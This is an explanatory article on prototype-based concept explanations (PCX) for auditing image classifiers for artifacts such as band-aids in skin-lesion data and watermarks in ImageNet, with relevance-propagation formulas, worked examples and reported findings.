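# Prototype-based concept explanations for finding artifacts in image classifiers

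## Artifacts, concepts and relevance scores

An image classifier assigns an image to one of a fixed set of classes, such as benign or malignant. It learns from labelled examples, and ordinary training does not restrict which image features it may use. It can therefore learn to use artifacts, which are features that have no valid bearing on the task but occur together with a label in the training data, such as a watermark or a ruler in the frame. Prototype-based concept explanations are one way to check for this after training. They score how much each internal feature contributed to each prediction, group the predictions of a class by these scores, and show a person one typical image per group, called the prototype.

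### Band-aids beside benign lesions

The International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC) archive, a public collection of close-up photographs of skin lesions, contains a much-studied artifact. Many of the benign images show a coloured sticker on the skin next to the lesion. Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretations are Useful*, call these stickers band-aids, while other researchers take them for colour calibration charts or identification markers. Nauta, Walsh and colleagues (2021), in *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models*, found them in 8,973 of 19,298 benign images (46%) and in none of 2,506 malignant ones.

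The imbalance comes from how the ISIC Archive grew. Creswell, Pouplin and Bharath (2018) report in *Denoising Adversarial Autoencoders* that over 9,000 of the nearly 14,000 images the archive then held showed benign lesions in children, with colour-coded identifier patches. The archive still lists a collection called "Moles in children", with 9,251 images, all benign. So the patches used to mark images in one collection became a sign that a lesion is benign.

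A model that has learned this sign would fail on a melanoma with a band-aid next to it, and test accuracy would not reveal the problem. Researchers usually make the test set by holding back a random part of the same collection (Nauta and colleagues held back 20%), so its band-aids also appear beside benign lesions, and a model that relies on them classifies those images correctly. Nauta and colleagues' classifier called 99.9% of the benign test images with band-aids benign. A second classifier, which they trained after painting artificial skin over the band-aids, also scored 99.9% on those images.

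Lower accuracy on images without band-aids is weak evidence that a model relies on band-aids, because the images with band-aids are probably easier to classify. In *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors* (2026), a skin-lesion model was right on 79% of images overall, 87.5% of those with patches and 61.5% of the clean ones. Nauta and colleagues saw a similar gap in specificity, the share of benign images that the model calls benign: 0.750 on the full test set and 0.537 without the band-aid images. But their second classifier, which had no band-aids to learn from, showed nearly the same gap (0.775 and 0.586). Rieger and colleagues report the same pattern in AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random malignant image above a random benign one. It was 0.93 on all images and 0.87 on those without band-aids, compared with 0.93 and 0.88 for a model trained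 only on images without them. *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* (2023) suggests that the band-aid images may be easier because some of them show the lesion at a smaller scale.

A classifier relies on an artifact if its prediction changes when someone adds or removes the artifact and leaves the rest of the image alone. Testing this directly gives better evidence. Nauta and colleagues copied band-aids from benign images and pasted them into 361 malignant test images. Sensitivity, the share of malignant images that the model calls malignant, fell from 0.886 to 0.191. They also painted over the band-aids in benign images, which lowered specificity on those images from 0.999 to 0.788. The second classifier's specificity barely changed, falling to 0.993.

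The second classifier's sensitivity also fell, from 0.839 to 0.512, when band-aids appeared beside malignant lesions, although its training images contained none. The researchers suspect that an unfamiliar object makes its predictions unreliable. If so, the learned correlation accounts for only part of the first classifier's much larger drop.

### What an auditor needs to know

An auditor inspects a trained model for reliance on artifacts. The test with pasted band-aids requires her to know about band-aids already and to be able to cut them out of a picture, a limitation that Nauta and colleagues acknowledge. In the harder case, she has a model and many images but no list of suspected artifacts. She wants to know whether the model relies on an artifact, what it is, and how many predictions it affects.

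Counting artifacts in the data does not show whether a model relies on them. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) defines a spurious correlation as an association in the data between the target and a feature that is irrelevant to the task. A shortcut arises when a model bases its decisions on that association. The correlation may exist in the world at large, as with waterbirds, which appear more often in front of water. It may also come from how the images were collected, for instance if only the waterbird photographs carry a photographer's signature. Band-aids are an example of the second kind, since they do not protect against melanoma.

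Other artifacts in the same archive have weaker ties to the diagnosis. *Debiasing Skin Lesion Datasets and Models?* (2020) labelled seven kinds by hand, including hair, rulers, ink markings and dark corners, in 2,594 ISIC images and found only modest correlations with malignancy. These correlations cannot establish whether or how a particular model uses the artifacts.

Why would a model use an artifact when the lesion is there to be used? Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, locate one cause in the quantity that training minimises. Sort the images into groups $g$, one for each combination of label and artifact, and let $\ell(f(x),y)$ be the penalty when the model $f$ makes its prediction for an image $x$ with the label $y$. Standard training minimises the average loss, which can be low while the loss in the worst group is high:

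$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{avg}}=\mathbb{E}_{g}\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\mid g}\,[\ell(f(x),y)],\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{worst}}=\max_{g}\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\mid g}\,[\ell(f(x),y)].$$

The average loss does not account for the artifact. If the artifact is correlated with the label and easier to learn than the relevant features, a model trained this way will rely on it. In the ISIC case, even the worst-group loss would miss the dangerous error, because the data contain benign lesions with and without band-aids but malignant lesions only without them. Malignant lesions with band-aids are the most important group, and no loss computed on these images can measure errors on it, so Nauta and colleagues had to make such images themselves.

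An artifact is easier to find if the auditor can name it in advance. She can then gather images with and without it and test for it directly, for example with a concept activation vector (CAV), a direction in the network's activation space that she estimates from the two sets of images. If nobody has named the artifact, she first has to notice it and then recognise it as an artifact.

It also matters whether the artifact occupies a specific area of the image. Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025), in *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, separate localised objects, such as band-aids and rulers, from artifacts that cannot be outlined, such as a slight shift in colour or brightness between two scanners. Localised artifacts can sometimes be cropped out. *Quantifying acceptable artefact ranges for dermatologic classification algorithms* cropped out coloured disks by hand because its early networks were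 using them as cues. Cropping does not correct a shift in brightness, and it fails for localised artifacts that lie across the lesion, as hair often does.

How often an artifact appears within a class also affects how easily it can be found. Band-aids appear in almost half of the benign images in this archive, so a search for unusual predictions could miss them. Artifacts can be just as common across a whole dataset. In *DermArtifactDB*, Gómez-Martínez, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues (2026) labelled 19,000 images from the 2019 ISIC data and found hair in 56.8% of them, dark corners in 32.7% and ruler markings in 20.3%. A rare artifact, on the other hand, may affect too few predictions to form a group of its own.

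### Layers, neurons and activations

To look for artifacts inside a deep network, the auditor needs to know roughly how it works. The network processes an image in layers, each of which computes new numbers from those of the layer below. Each neuron in a layer computes one of these numbers. It multiplies each of its inputs by a learned weight, adds up the products and, in the most common design, replaces a negative total with zero. The result, called the neuron's activation, measures how strongly the neuron responds to the image.

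In a convolutional layer, the same small set of weights slides across the whole image and produces a grid of activations called a channel, with one activation for each position. A channel that responds to blue ink has high values wherever there is ink. Researchers often reduce the grid to a single number by taking its sum or maximum, and many then call the channel a neuron. Nauta and colleagues trained VGG16, a standard network design with thirteen convolutional layers followed by three layers in which every neuron takes input from all neurons in the layer below. The last layer outputs two numbers, the class scores for benign and malignant, which a final step converts into probabilities.

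An activation shows that a neuron responded. It leaves open whether the response made any difference to the class score.

### From activation to relevance

Relevance fills this gap. It is the share of a class score that an attribution method assigns to a pixel, a neuron or a concept. Two attribution methods recur in the work on prototypes, and the simpler one is Input×Gradient. For a neuron $j$ with activation $a_j$ and a class score $y$, it multiplies the activation by the gradient, that is, by the rate at which the score changes when the activation changes slightly:

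$$R_j = a_j\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial a_j}.$$

In the last layer the gradient is just the weight $w_j$ that connects the neuron to the class, so $R_j = a_j w_j$.

In a hypothetical network, two neurons feed the score for "benign". One responds to hair and has an activation of 5, but its weight for this class is 0. The other responds to band-aids and has an activation of 2 and a weight of 1.5. The score is $5 \times 0 + 2 \times 1.5 = 3$, so the hair neuron has a relevance of 0 and the band-aid neuron a relevance of 3. Ranking the neurons by activation would put the hair neuron first, even though it contributes nothing to this score. The relevance scores apply only to "benign". The hair neuron may have a large weight for "malignant", in which case its relevance for that class would also be large.

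Layer-wise Relevance Propagation (LRP) reaches the same numbers in the last layer by another route and then continues downwards. It starts with the class score and hands it back layer by layer, in proportion to what each neuron contributed. Let $k$ be a neuron whose relevance $R_k$ is already known, and let $w_{jk}$ be the weight from neuron $j$ in the layer below to $k$. The basic rule is

$$R_j=\sum_k \frac{a_j w_{jk}}{\sum_{i} a_i w_{ik}}\;R_k .$$

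The fraction is the part of $k$'s total input that came from $j$. If the neurons have no bias term (a constant added to their input), the fractions for each $k$ add up to 1, so the total relevance stays the same as it is passed down through the layers. The denominator can come close to zero, so a common variant, the ε-rule, adds a small number to it to keep the division stable, but this loses a little relevance at each step.

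Suppose the band-aid neuron takes its input from two neurons in the layer below. One responds to saturated colour, with activation 3 and weight 1, and the other to skin texture, with activation 2 and weight −0.5. Their contributions add up to $3 - 1 = 2$, the band-aid neuron's activation from before. The colour neuron contributed 3/2 of this total, so it receives a relevance of $3/2 \times 3 = 4.5$. The texture neuron contributed −1/2 of it and receives −1.5, which means it counted against "benign". The two relevances sum to 3, the relevance of the band-aid neuron. The hair neuron has no relevance to pass down. Input×Gradient would give the same values here, and the two methods agree in general for networks of this kind without bias terms, as long as LRP uses the basic rule.

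The example also shows why a relevance score does not by itself measure reliance. Switching off the colour neuron lowers the input to the band-aid neuron to −1, which the network replaces with zero. The class score then falls by 3, to 0, although the colour neuron's relevance was 4.5. A neuron's relevance is guaranteed to equal this change in score only in the last layer. Even there, switching off a neuron differs from removing the band-aid from the picture, because other neurons may also respond to the band-aid.

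### What counts as a concept

An auditor can do little with a relevance of 3 for neuron 217 without knowing what the neuron responds to. The usual way to find out is to look at the images that give the neuron its highest activation or its highest relevance. Pahde and colleagues describe both procedures and note that choosing images by relevance ties the neuron to its effect on a particular class. If all the top images show a ruler, the auditor will assume the neuron responds to rulers. In this literature, a concept is what a neuron, or a direction in a layer's activation space, responds to, as far as a person can recognise it. The label is the auditor's interpretation of some images, and a suitable one may not exist.

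The activation space has one axis for each neuron in the layer, and every image is a point in it. A direction can run along a single axis or combine several neurons in fixed proportions. Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary*, the paper that introduced the method Prototypical Concept-based Explanations (PCX), write this as

$$\mathbf{a}(\mathbf{x})=\mathbf{U}\,\boldsymbol{\nu}(\mathbf{x}),$$

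where $\mathbf{a}(\mathbf{x})$ lists the activations for the image $\mathbf{x}$, each column of $\mathbf{U}$ is the direction of one concept, and $\boldsymbol{\nu}(\mathbf{x})$ records how much of each concept the image contains. They then let every concept be a single neuron, so that $\boldsymbol{\nu}(\mathbf{x})$ and $\mathbf{a}(\mathbf{x})$ are the same list. They give two reasons: the choice is simple, and the equation holds exactly, whereas some sets of learned directions reproduce the activations only approximately.

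The drawback of treating neurons as concepts is that networks do not have to store one concept per neuron. A neuron may respond to several unrelated things, and several neurons may respond to the same one. If three neurons shared the band-aid's relevance of 3 equally, each would have a relevance of 1, and none might stand out. Pahde and colleagues compared single neurons with directions estimated from labelled examples, testing how well each ranked images with a known artifact above images without it. The directions generally did better, even against the best neuron they could find. But estimating and testing them this way requires artifact labels, which an auditor who is still searching does not have. Splitting a concept over several neurons may also cause fewer problems when she groups predictions than when she examines neurons individually, because neurons that respond to a band-aid should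 tend to gain relevance together in images that contain one.

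## How prototypes are computed from latent relevances

PCX groups the predictions of a class by the combination of concepts relevant to each one. It works on a trained network without changing the weights or requiring artifact labels. Dreyer and colleagues presented it at a 2024 workshop of CVPR, a computer vision conference.

The auditor chooses one layer of the network and computes a concept relevance vector in that layer for every training image of a class. She then fits a Gaussian mixture model (GMM), a probability distribution made of several bell-shaped components, to these vectors. The centre of each component is a prototype, which she can visualise by looking at the training image whose vector is nearest to it. The relevances are called "latent" because they belong to neurons inside the network rather than to pixels.

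### From an image to a relevance vector

Suppose the auditor examines the class "carton" in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs that researchers commonly use with 1,000 object classes. She runs a training image through the network, takes the score for "carton" and applies an attribution method such as LRP to pass this score down to the chosen layer. In a convolutional layer, the neuron at position $(u,v)$ of channel $i$ now has a relevance $R_{iuv}$. She adds up the relevances in each channel and divides the sums by their total absolute size:

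$$\nu_i=\sum_{u,v}R_{iuv},\qquad \nu_i'=\frac{\nu_i}{\sum_j|\nu_j|}.$$

An entry of 0.06 means that the channel contributed 6% of the layer's total absolute relevance, in favour of the class. A negative entry means that the channel counted against the class. The last convolutional layer of VGG16 has 512 channels, so that layer represents each image as a list of 512 numbers. From here on, $\boldsymbol{\nu}$ stands for the normalised list.

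The sum over positions discards where in the image a concept appeared, so a watermark in a corner and the same watermark in the centre can produce the same vector. This suits a search for artifacts, whose position often varies between images. The division discards the size of the class score. If one image has a high class score and another has a low one, but the concepts contributed in the same proportions, the two vectors are identical.

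The same method works for models that outline objects or draw boxes around them. *Concept-based explanations of Segmentation and Detection models in Natural Disaster Management* (2026) sums the relevances over all positions to get one value per channel, then clusters the resulting vectors with a GMM.

Earlier methods modelled each class with a single bell-shaped distribution of activations. Dreyer and colleagues replaced activations with relevances, because an image activates many channels that don't affect its class score. They also allowed several components per class, since a model may recognise the same kind of object in several ways. Their example is flamingos, which people photograph from different distances and angles.

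### From relevance vectors to prototypes

Each vector is a point in a space with one axis per concept, and predictions that drew on similar concepts lie close together. The GMM describes how the points of class $k$ are distributed:

$$p^k(\boldsymbol{\nu})=\sum_i\lambda_i^k\,p_i^k(\boldsymbol{\nu}),\qquad \lambda_i^k\ge 0,\quad \sum_i\lambda_i^k=1.$$

Each component $p_i^k$ is a multivariate Gaussian, the bell curve in $n$ dimensions, where $n$ is the number of concepts:

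$$p_i^k(\boldsymbol{\nu})=\frac{\exp\!\left(-\tfrac12\,(\boldsymbol{\Delta}_i^k)^\top(\boldsymbol{\Sigma}_i^k)^{-1}\boldsymbol{\Delta}_i^k\right)}{\sqrt{(2\pi)^n\det\boldsymbol{\Sigma}_i^k}},\qquad \boldsymbol{\Delta}_i^k=\boldsymbol{\nu}-\boldsymbol{\mu}_i^k.$$

The mean $\boldsymbol{\mu}_i^k$ is the centre of the component, and $\boldsymbol{\Delta}_i^k$ is the difference between the vector and this centre. The covariance matrix $\boldsymbol{\Sigma}_i^k$ describes how far the points spread along each axis and which concepts tend to increase and decrease together. The weight $\lambda_i^k$ is roughly the share of the class's training images that the component accounts for.

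The user chooses the number of components, and an algorithm finds their positions. Dreyer and colleagues start with k-means, which places that many centres, assigns each vector to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its vectors, and repeats the last two steps until little changes. They then fit the GMM from these centres, which is usually done with expectation–maximisation. This procedure alternates between estimating the probability that each vector came from each component and using these probabilities to recalculate the weights, means and covariances, so a vector between two groups counts partly towards both.

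After the fit, each mean is a prototype. *Prototypical Concept-based Explanations*, a summary from the developers' institute, Fraunhofer HHI in Berlin, describes a prototype as standing for several similar explanations. A mean usually does not match any real image exactly, so Dreyer and colleagues show the closest training image in its place. Many of their figures show the six closest images, along with the number of training images for which that prototype is the nearest.

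Six images are more informative than one. In a single picture of a carton with a watermark, the carton may also be brown and photographed from above on a white background, and any of these features might be the reason for the group. Six pictures can still share several features, but the entries of $\boldsymbol{\mu}_i^k$ narrow them down, because the largest entries belong to the concepts that contributed most to the class score in this group.

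### Comparing a prediction with the prototypes

The fitted distributions can also be applied to predictions that played no part in the fit. The log-likelihood measures how typical a prediction is of class $k$ as a whole:

$$L^k(\boldsymbol{\nu})=\log p^k(\boldsymbol{\nu}).$$

To find the prototype that suits the prediction best, the auditor compares the components one by one:

$$\rho^*(\boldsymbol{\nu})=\operatorname*{argmax}_{k,i}\;\log p_i^k(\boldsymbol{\nu}).$$

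The difference vector $\boldsymbol{\Delta}_i^k$ from the density formula shows how the prediction departs from a given prototype. Dreyer and colleagues call a concept overused if its entry is large and positive, meaning that the prediction used it more than the prototype does, and underused if its entry is large and negative. One of their flamingo predictions overused water and underused the colour red.

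The assignment rule leaves out the weights $\lambda_i^k$, so a prototype gets no advantage from covering more images. The rule also compares the prototypes of all classes, so the best match may belong to a class other than the predicted one. This comparison is possible because all prototypes from one layer share the same axes. Lapuschkin (2024), a co-developer of PCX, lists this among the method's advantages in the slides of a talk. The rule always returns a prototype, even for a prediction that resembles none of them, so the auditor needs to check the log-likelihood separately and set the value below which she treats a prediction as an outlier.

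Lapuschkin also notes that fitting and predicting are separate steps. The user fits the mixture once, and each new image then requires only one forward pass, one backward pass and a comparison with the stored prototypes.

### A numerical example

The following numbers are invented for illustration. A layer has three concepts (cardboard texture, box edges and watermark), and the class "carton" has two prototypes, with weights of 0.7 and 0.3. The standard deviation is 0.1 in every dimension, and the concepts vary independently within each component. The table compares a new prediction with both prototypes.

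| Concept | Prototype 1 | Prototype 2 | New prediction | Difference from 1 | Difference from 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cardboard texture | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0.05 |
| Box edges | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.20 | −0.20 | 0.00 |
| Watermark | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.55 | 0.45 | −0.05 |

With independent concepts and equal standard deviations $\sigma$, the log-density of a component simplifies to

$$\log p_i(\boldsymbol{\nu})=-\tfrac{3}{2}\log(2\pi)-3\log\sigma-\frac{\lVert\boldsymbol{\Delta}_i\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}.$$

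The first two terms are the same for both prototypes and add up to −2.76 + 6.91 = 4.15. For the first prototype, the squared differences sum to 0.0625 + 0.04 + 0.2025 = 0.305. Dividing by $2\sigma^2 = 0.02$ gives 15.25, so the log-density is 4.15 − 15.25 ≈ −11.1. For the second prototype, the squared differences sum to only 0.005, and the log-density is 4.15 − 0.25 ≈ 3.9. The prediction therefore belongs to the second prototype. (A log-density can be positive because a density, unlike a probability, can exceed 1 when the distribution is narrow.)

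The log-likelihood of the class includes the weights:

$$L(\boldsymbol{\nu})=\log\!\left(0.7\,e^{-11.1}+0.3\,e^{3.9}\right)\approx 2.7.$$

A vector exactly at the second prototype would score 2.95, so this prediction is quite typical of the class. A prediction halfway between the prototypes, at (0.35, 0.3, 0.35), has a log-density of −0.6 under each prototype, and the log-likelihood of the class is also −0.6. The prototypes are tied, so the slightest change in the vector would determine which one the prediction is assigned to. The low log-likelihood shows that neither prototype describes the prediction well.

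Compared with the first prototype, the new prediction overuses the watermark by 0.45 and underuses cardboard texture and box edges by 0.25 and 0.2. These differences sum to zero because the entries are positive shares that add up to 1. An underused concept may therefore have contributed as much as usual in absolute terms. For example, if the relevances of cardboard, edges and watermark were 5, 4 and 1 before normalisation, their shares would match the first prototype. If a strong watermark then raises the last value to 13.5 while cardboard and edges contribute as much as before, the shares become 0.22, 0.18 and 0.60, which is almost the second prototype.

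The example also leaves out correlations between concepts, which a full covariance matrix includes. Dreyer and colleagues split the exponent into contributions from single concepts and from pairs. Suppose texture and edges usually rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.8, and a prediction deviates by one standard deviation in each. The squared distance from the prototype, $\boldsymbol{\Delta}^\top\boldsymbol{\Sigma}^{-1}\boldsymbol{\Delta}$, is about 1.1 for these two concepts if both are higher than usual, but 10 if one is higher and the other lower. The entries of the difference vector have the same size in both cases, so an auditor who looks only at them would miss that the second combination is much more unusual.

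### Concept heatmaps

So far, a prototype is a list of channel numbers, each with its share of the relevance. To interpret it, the auditor needs to know what the most relevant channels respond to and where it appears in the image. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2023) provides the tools PCX uses for both.

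An ordinary LRP heatmap shows the relevance of each pixel after the class score has passed through all the channels of every layer. Concept Relevance Propagation (CRP) restricts this backward pass to one concept. It proceeds as usual from the class score to the chosen layer, where it sets the relevance of every channel except one to zero. Then it continues to the pixels. In the notation of the basic LRP rule, the step below the chosen layer becomes

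$$R_j=\sum_k\frac{a_jw_{jk}}{\sum_i a_iw_{ik}}\;m_k\,R_k,$$

where $m_k$ is 1 if neuron $k$ belongs to the selected channel and 0 otherwise. LRP already does something similar at the output, where it starts from the score of one class and ignores the others. A user can also select several channels in one layer, which shows the pixels that contributed through any of them. If she selects channels in different layers, the heatmap shows only what passed through both.

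If all relevance flows through the chosen layer, the concept heatmaps of its channels add up to the ordinary heatmap. If the LRP rule also loses no relevance between that layer and the input, the pixels in each concept heatmap sum to the concept's entry in the relevance vector before normalisation. The heatmap then shows how the relevance in that entry is distributed over the image.

Splitting a heatmap by concept can reveal contributions that are hard to see in the ordinary heatmap. In Achtibat and colleagues' example of a dog, the concept "fur" contributed more to the score than "eye", but the ordinary heatmap highlights the eye because the relevance of "eye" falls on a few pixels while that of "fur" spreads over the whole body. In another example, the ordinary heatmap of a Northern Flicker, a North American woodpecker, highlights mainly the head. The concept heatmaps show that the model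 also used dots on the torso and stripes on the wings, and that the dotted texture contributed most. A faint watermark across the whole picture might go unnoticed in an ordinary heatmap because its relevance would also be spread over many pixels.

The backward pass can also start at the channel, using its activations in place of a class score. The heatmap then shows what the channel responded to, whether or not this affected the class score. The hair neuron in the earlier example was active but had no weight for "benign". Its heatmap would be blank if the backward pass started from the "benign" score, but would show the hair if it started from the neuron's activation.

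### Reference images and Relevance Maximization

A concept heatmap marks a place in one image, but to work out what the channel found there, the auditor has to compare other images that excite it. With $z_i(\mathbf{x})$ as the activation at position $i$ of the channel, Activation Maximization ranks the images $\mathbf{x}$ in a dataset by

$$\mathcal{T}^{\text{act}}_{\text{sum}}(\mathbf{x})=\sum_i z_i(\mathbf{x})\qquad\text{or}\qquad \mathcal{T}^{\text{act}}_{\max}(\mathbf{x})=\max_i z_i(\mathbf{x})$$

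and shows the images at the top of the ranking. Achtibat and colleagues proposed Relevance Maximization, which replaces the activation with the relevance for a class $y$:

$$\mathcal{T}^{\text{rel}}_{\text{sum}}(\mathbf{x})=\sum_i R_i(\mathbf{x}\,|\,y)\qquad\text{or}\qquad \mathcal{T}^{\text{rel}}_{\max}(\mathbf{x})=\max_i R_i(\mathbf{x}\,|\,y).$$

The class can be the true one, the predicted one or any other that the user wants to examine.

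When the researchers ranked images by activation, channel 361 in a VGG16 network trained on ImageNet appeared to detect thin white lines, such as spider webs and whiskers. When they ranked the images by relevance, most of the top ones showed written characters. Many came from classes such as "safe", "whistle", "mop" and "can opener", where some training images carry a watermark in thin white lettering. This artifact is hard to see with the naked eye, and concept heatmaps helped the researchers find it. The network also uses the channel legitimately, to recognise the whiskers of a puma and the web in "spider web".

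The two rankings can differ because a high activation may have no effect on later layers. For example, a neuron in the next layer might add two features with weights of 1 and −2 and replace negative totals with zero. An image with activations of 6 and 5 gives a total of −4, so the neuron outputs zero and passes no relevance back to either feature. An image with activations of 3 and 1 gives a total of 1, so the first feature receives positive relevance and the second receives negative relevance. Activation Maximization ranks the first image higher for both features, even though they have no effect on that image's score if this neuron is their only route to the output.

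Achtibat and colleagues found that activation and relevance can differ greatly in practice. The correlation between average activation and average relevance was only 0.11 across the neurons of one channel in an intermediate layer of a ResNet, another standard network design. One VGG16 channel responded most strongly to brightly coloured cars and to vegetables with a coarse pattern, but the images in which it was most relevant included alligators. It was the second most relevant channel in its layer for the top alligator image, with 5.1% of the total absolute relevance. It ranked 27th, with 0.8%, for the image that activated it most, an ambulance.

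In the first layer of a network, researchers can check the result against the weights, which act directly on the red, green and blue values of the pixels. Achtibat and colleagues compared two channels in a bird classifier that both responded strongly to green. The relevance ranking suggested that the network used one of them to detect yellow. The weights support this, because that channel suppresses blue, the opposite of yellow, while the other suppresses red.

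Relevance Maximization also seems to depend less on whether the user takes the sum or the maximum. Summing favours textures that fill the image, while the maximum favours small objects, and the user does not know in advance which kind of concept a channel represents. For one channel, three of the four rankings produced maritime scenes, but ranking by maximum activation mostly produced the legs of long-haired dogs. The relevance rankings agreed with each other more often than the activation rankings did, but this does not establish that they describe the concept better. Achtibat and colleagues acknowledge that this is hard to measure and suggest looking at images from both relevance and activation rankings.

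Whole reference images can be misleading because they contain much besides the concept, so Achtibat and colleagues crop each one to the region that the most active or most relevant neuron can receive input from. They then compute a concept heatmap for the crop and black out the parts where the heatmap is below 40% of its maximum. In one set of images, a red dot on a bird's head distracted even the researchers, but the channel was responding to the stripes on the bird's breast.

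The reference images also depend on which images are ranked. When Achtibat and colleagues ranked images separately for each class, the reference images for a channel for the colour red showed strawberries, the stripes on ambulances, and the red combs and wattles of hens. Ranking within one class shows more clearly how the model uses the channel for that class. But if all the reference images show cartons, an auditor could easily mistake a watermark channel for a carton channel. Images from several classes make the shared feature easier to see.

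### The choices left to the user

Users of PCX have to choose its settings. To compare settings, Dreyer and colleagues ran two tests on ImageNet, each with eight classes from one animal family, such as terriers or snakes. The first test measures coverage, the share of held-out images that PCX assigns to the prototype of their own class. The second measures how well the likelihood separates images of these eight classes from images of five other classes in the same family. Both tests use known classes in place of the unknown groups within a class, so they provide only indirect evidence that a setting would isolate an artifact.

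Each set of prototypes describes only one layer. Higher layers generally scored better, and most of the published prototypes for VGG16 come from its last convolutional layer. Channels in low layers tend to respond to colours, edges and simple textures, while those in high layers respond more often to objects and their parts. An artifact may be spread over many channels in one layer but concentrated in a few in another, so it can make sense to repeat the analysis in several layers.

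Dreyer and colleagues chose LRP with the ε-rule to compute relevances. They also tried a composite version, which counts only positive contributions in the convolutional layers. This version reduces noise in very deep networks and made the prototypes more stable when recomputed on different subsets of the images. For VGG16, stability rose from 91.7 to 98.1 out of 100. But it also spread relevance more evenly over the concepts, which makes a prototype harder to interpret, and coverage fell from 56.4% to 42.3%.

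Input×Gradient gave almost the same coverage as the ε-rule on VGG16 (56.2%), but on the newer EfficientNet it reached only 50.8%, against 71.3% for the ε-rule. This is probably because the two methods are nearly equivalent only in networks that replace negative totals with zero, and EfficientNet uses a smooth function instead. The researchers left out SHAP and LIME, two popular methods that must run the network many times on altered copies of each image. They also left out Grad-CAM, which shows where the relevant features are but does not score individual channels.

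Like a GMM, k-means yields centres that can serve as prototypes, but it does not estimate covariances, so it assigns each new prediction to the nearest prototype by Euclidean distance. To separate the effects of the centres and the covariances, Dreyer and colleagues also tested a version that takes the centres from the GMM but ignores its covariances. The table gives the results in percent, averaged over the layers of each network.

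| Method | Coverage: VGG16 | ResNet-18 | EfficientNet-B0 | Outlier detection: VGG16 | ResNet-18 | EfficientNet-B0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k-means | 55.7 | 62.8 | 66.9 | 69.0 | 76.7 | 77.6 |
| GMM centres, Euclidean distance | 56.1 | 63.9 | 68.6 | 69.0 | 77.0 | 77.7 |
| Full GMM | 56.4 | 66.5 | 71.3 | 70.9 | 78.8 | 82.8 |

The full GMM was better throughout, though on VGG16 it improved coverage by less than one percentage point. Nearly all of the improvement in outlier detection came from the covariances, and it was largest when there were few prototypes. K-means may be good enough for an auditor who mainly wants to look at typical images, but the covariances matter more for flagging unusual predictions automatically.

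When the class "fireboat" has a single prototype, the images nearest to it show boats spraying a little water. With two or four prototypes, boats with fountains and boats without them have separate prototypes. In general, using more prototypes raised coverage, improved outlier detection, and concentrated the relevance in each prototype on fewer concepts. But the prototypes became less stable across subsets of the data, and the auditor has more of them to inspect.

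The researchers also tested whether the concepts that a prototype ranks highest matter for the prediction. They set the activations of these concepts to zero one after another and recorded how far the class score dropped. When they removed all the concepts, the number of prototypes made no significant difference. When they stopped after the first 10%, more prototypes led to a larger drop. Using more prototypes thus seems to better identify the most important concepts for an individual prediction, but not the order of the rest.

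Dreyer and colleagues have no automatic way to choose the number of prototypes and leave this to future work. They used eight per class to look for problems in the training data, six to examine individual predictions and one to detect images from unrelated datasets. The number matters for finding artifacts because a small group of images may only get its own prototype once the number is high enough. In the "carton" class, images of cats in cartons were outliers at first and formed a separate prototype when the researchers raised the number.

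However, each additional component leaves fewer images for the others, and Dreyer and colleagues warn that covariance estimates become unstable with few images. With 512 concepts, a full covariance matrix has 131,328 distinct entries, while an ImageNet class has roughly 1,300 training images. CUB-200, a collection of bird photographs that the researchers also used, has 5,994 training images, or about 30 for each of its 200 species. A covariance matrix estimated from 30 vectors of this length has no inverse, so the density formula works only if the software adds a small constant to the variances or imposes a simpler shape on the components. K-means avoids this problem but loses the information that the covariances provide.

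PCX can use single neurons as its concept basis, but it would also work with other directions, such as those found by factorisation. This choice comes before all the others because it defines the axes of the vectors. With different axes, the same predictions may form different groups, and a watermark spread over ten channels may become a single entry. The researchers say it is still an open question which basis people understand best.

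## What prototype audits have found

People who use explanations to find artifacts usually look for outliers, such as predictions whose explanations differ from the others in their class. Dreyer and colleagues argue that an auditor should also study a model's ordinary predictions. A search for outliers can miss a common artifact, such as the band-aids beside benign lesions.

Prototypes are also meant to save the auditor work. Explaining a single prediction can involve hundreds of concepts, and judging them image by image is slow and possibly biased. With eight prototypes for a class and six example images for each, the auditor looks at 48 images instead of the roughly 1,300 in an ImageNet class, and also reviews the concepts most relevant to each prototype. After that, software can match each new prediction to a prototype or flag it as an outlier.

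Comparing predictions with prototypes only works if the reviewer has judged the prototypes correctly. If the reviewer misses a watermark in one of them, later predictions that rely on the watermark will match that prototype and count as ordinary.

### Artifacts and errors in ImageNet

The class "carton" contains an artifact that showed up in ordinary predictions. Dreyer and colleagues found that the most relevant concept for the class's prototype in VGG16 was a grey Chinese watermark, which lies across the whole image and is easiest to see on a screen.

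They found a different problem in the same class by looking at outliers. On a two-dimensional map of all the training predictions for "carton", one cluster lay far from the prototype. It consisted of images of cats sitting in cartons, and cat concepts had contributed to the "carton" score. When the researchers allowed eight prototypes, one of them represented these images. Lapuschkin describes a systematic version of this step, in which the auditor gradually raises the number of prototypes and tracks which images move to see how the class divides into subclasses.

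The model also gave the images in the cat cluster a high probability of being cartons. That is weak evidence that the cats raised the probability, because the images do show cartons.

The watermark's effect is harder to isolate than the first analysis suggests. One of the most relevant concepts for the eight prototypes is a channel that responds to spider webs and other thin lines. Dreyer and colleagues think that either the watermark or the writing on the outside of the boxes triggers it. Writing is arguably a legitimate clue that an object is a carton, and high relevance for this channel does not show whether the model used the writing or the watermark.

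The researchers discovered the problem with "Windsor tie" while testing whether PCX could recognise images from unrelated datasets. PCX mistakenly accepted a blurry picture from LSUN, a collection of photographs of scenes and objects, as a normal Windsor tie. Blur was the most relevant concept for both this picture and the nearest prototype. Many training images of this class have a low resolution, and two of its eight prototypes depend heavily on blur. Two prototypes for "milk can" and one for "red-breasted merganser", a diving duck, also depend heavily on it.

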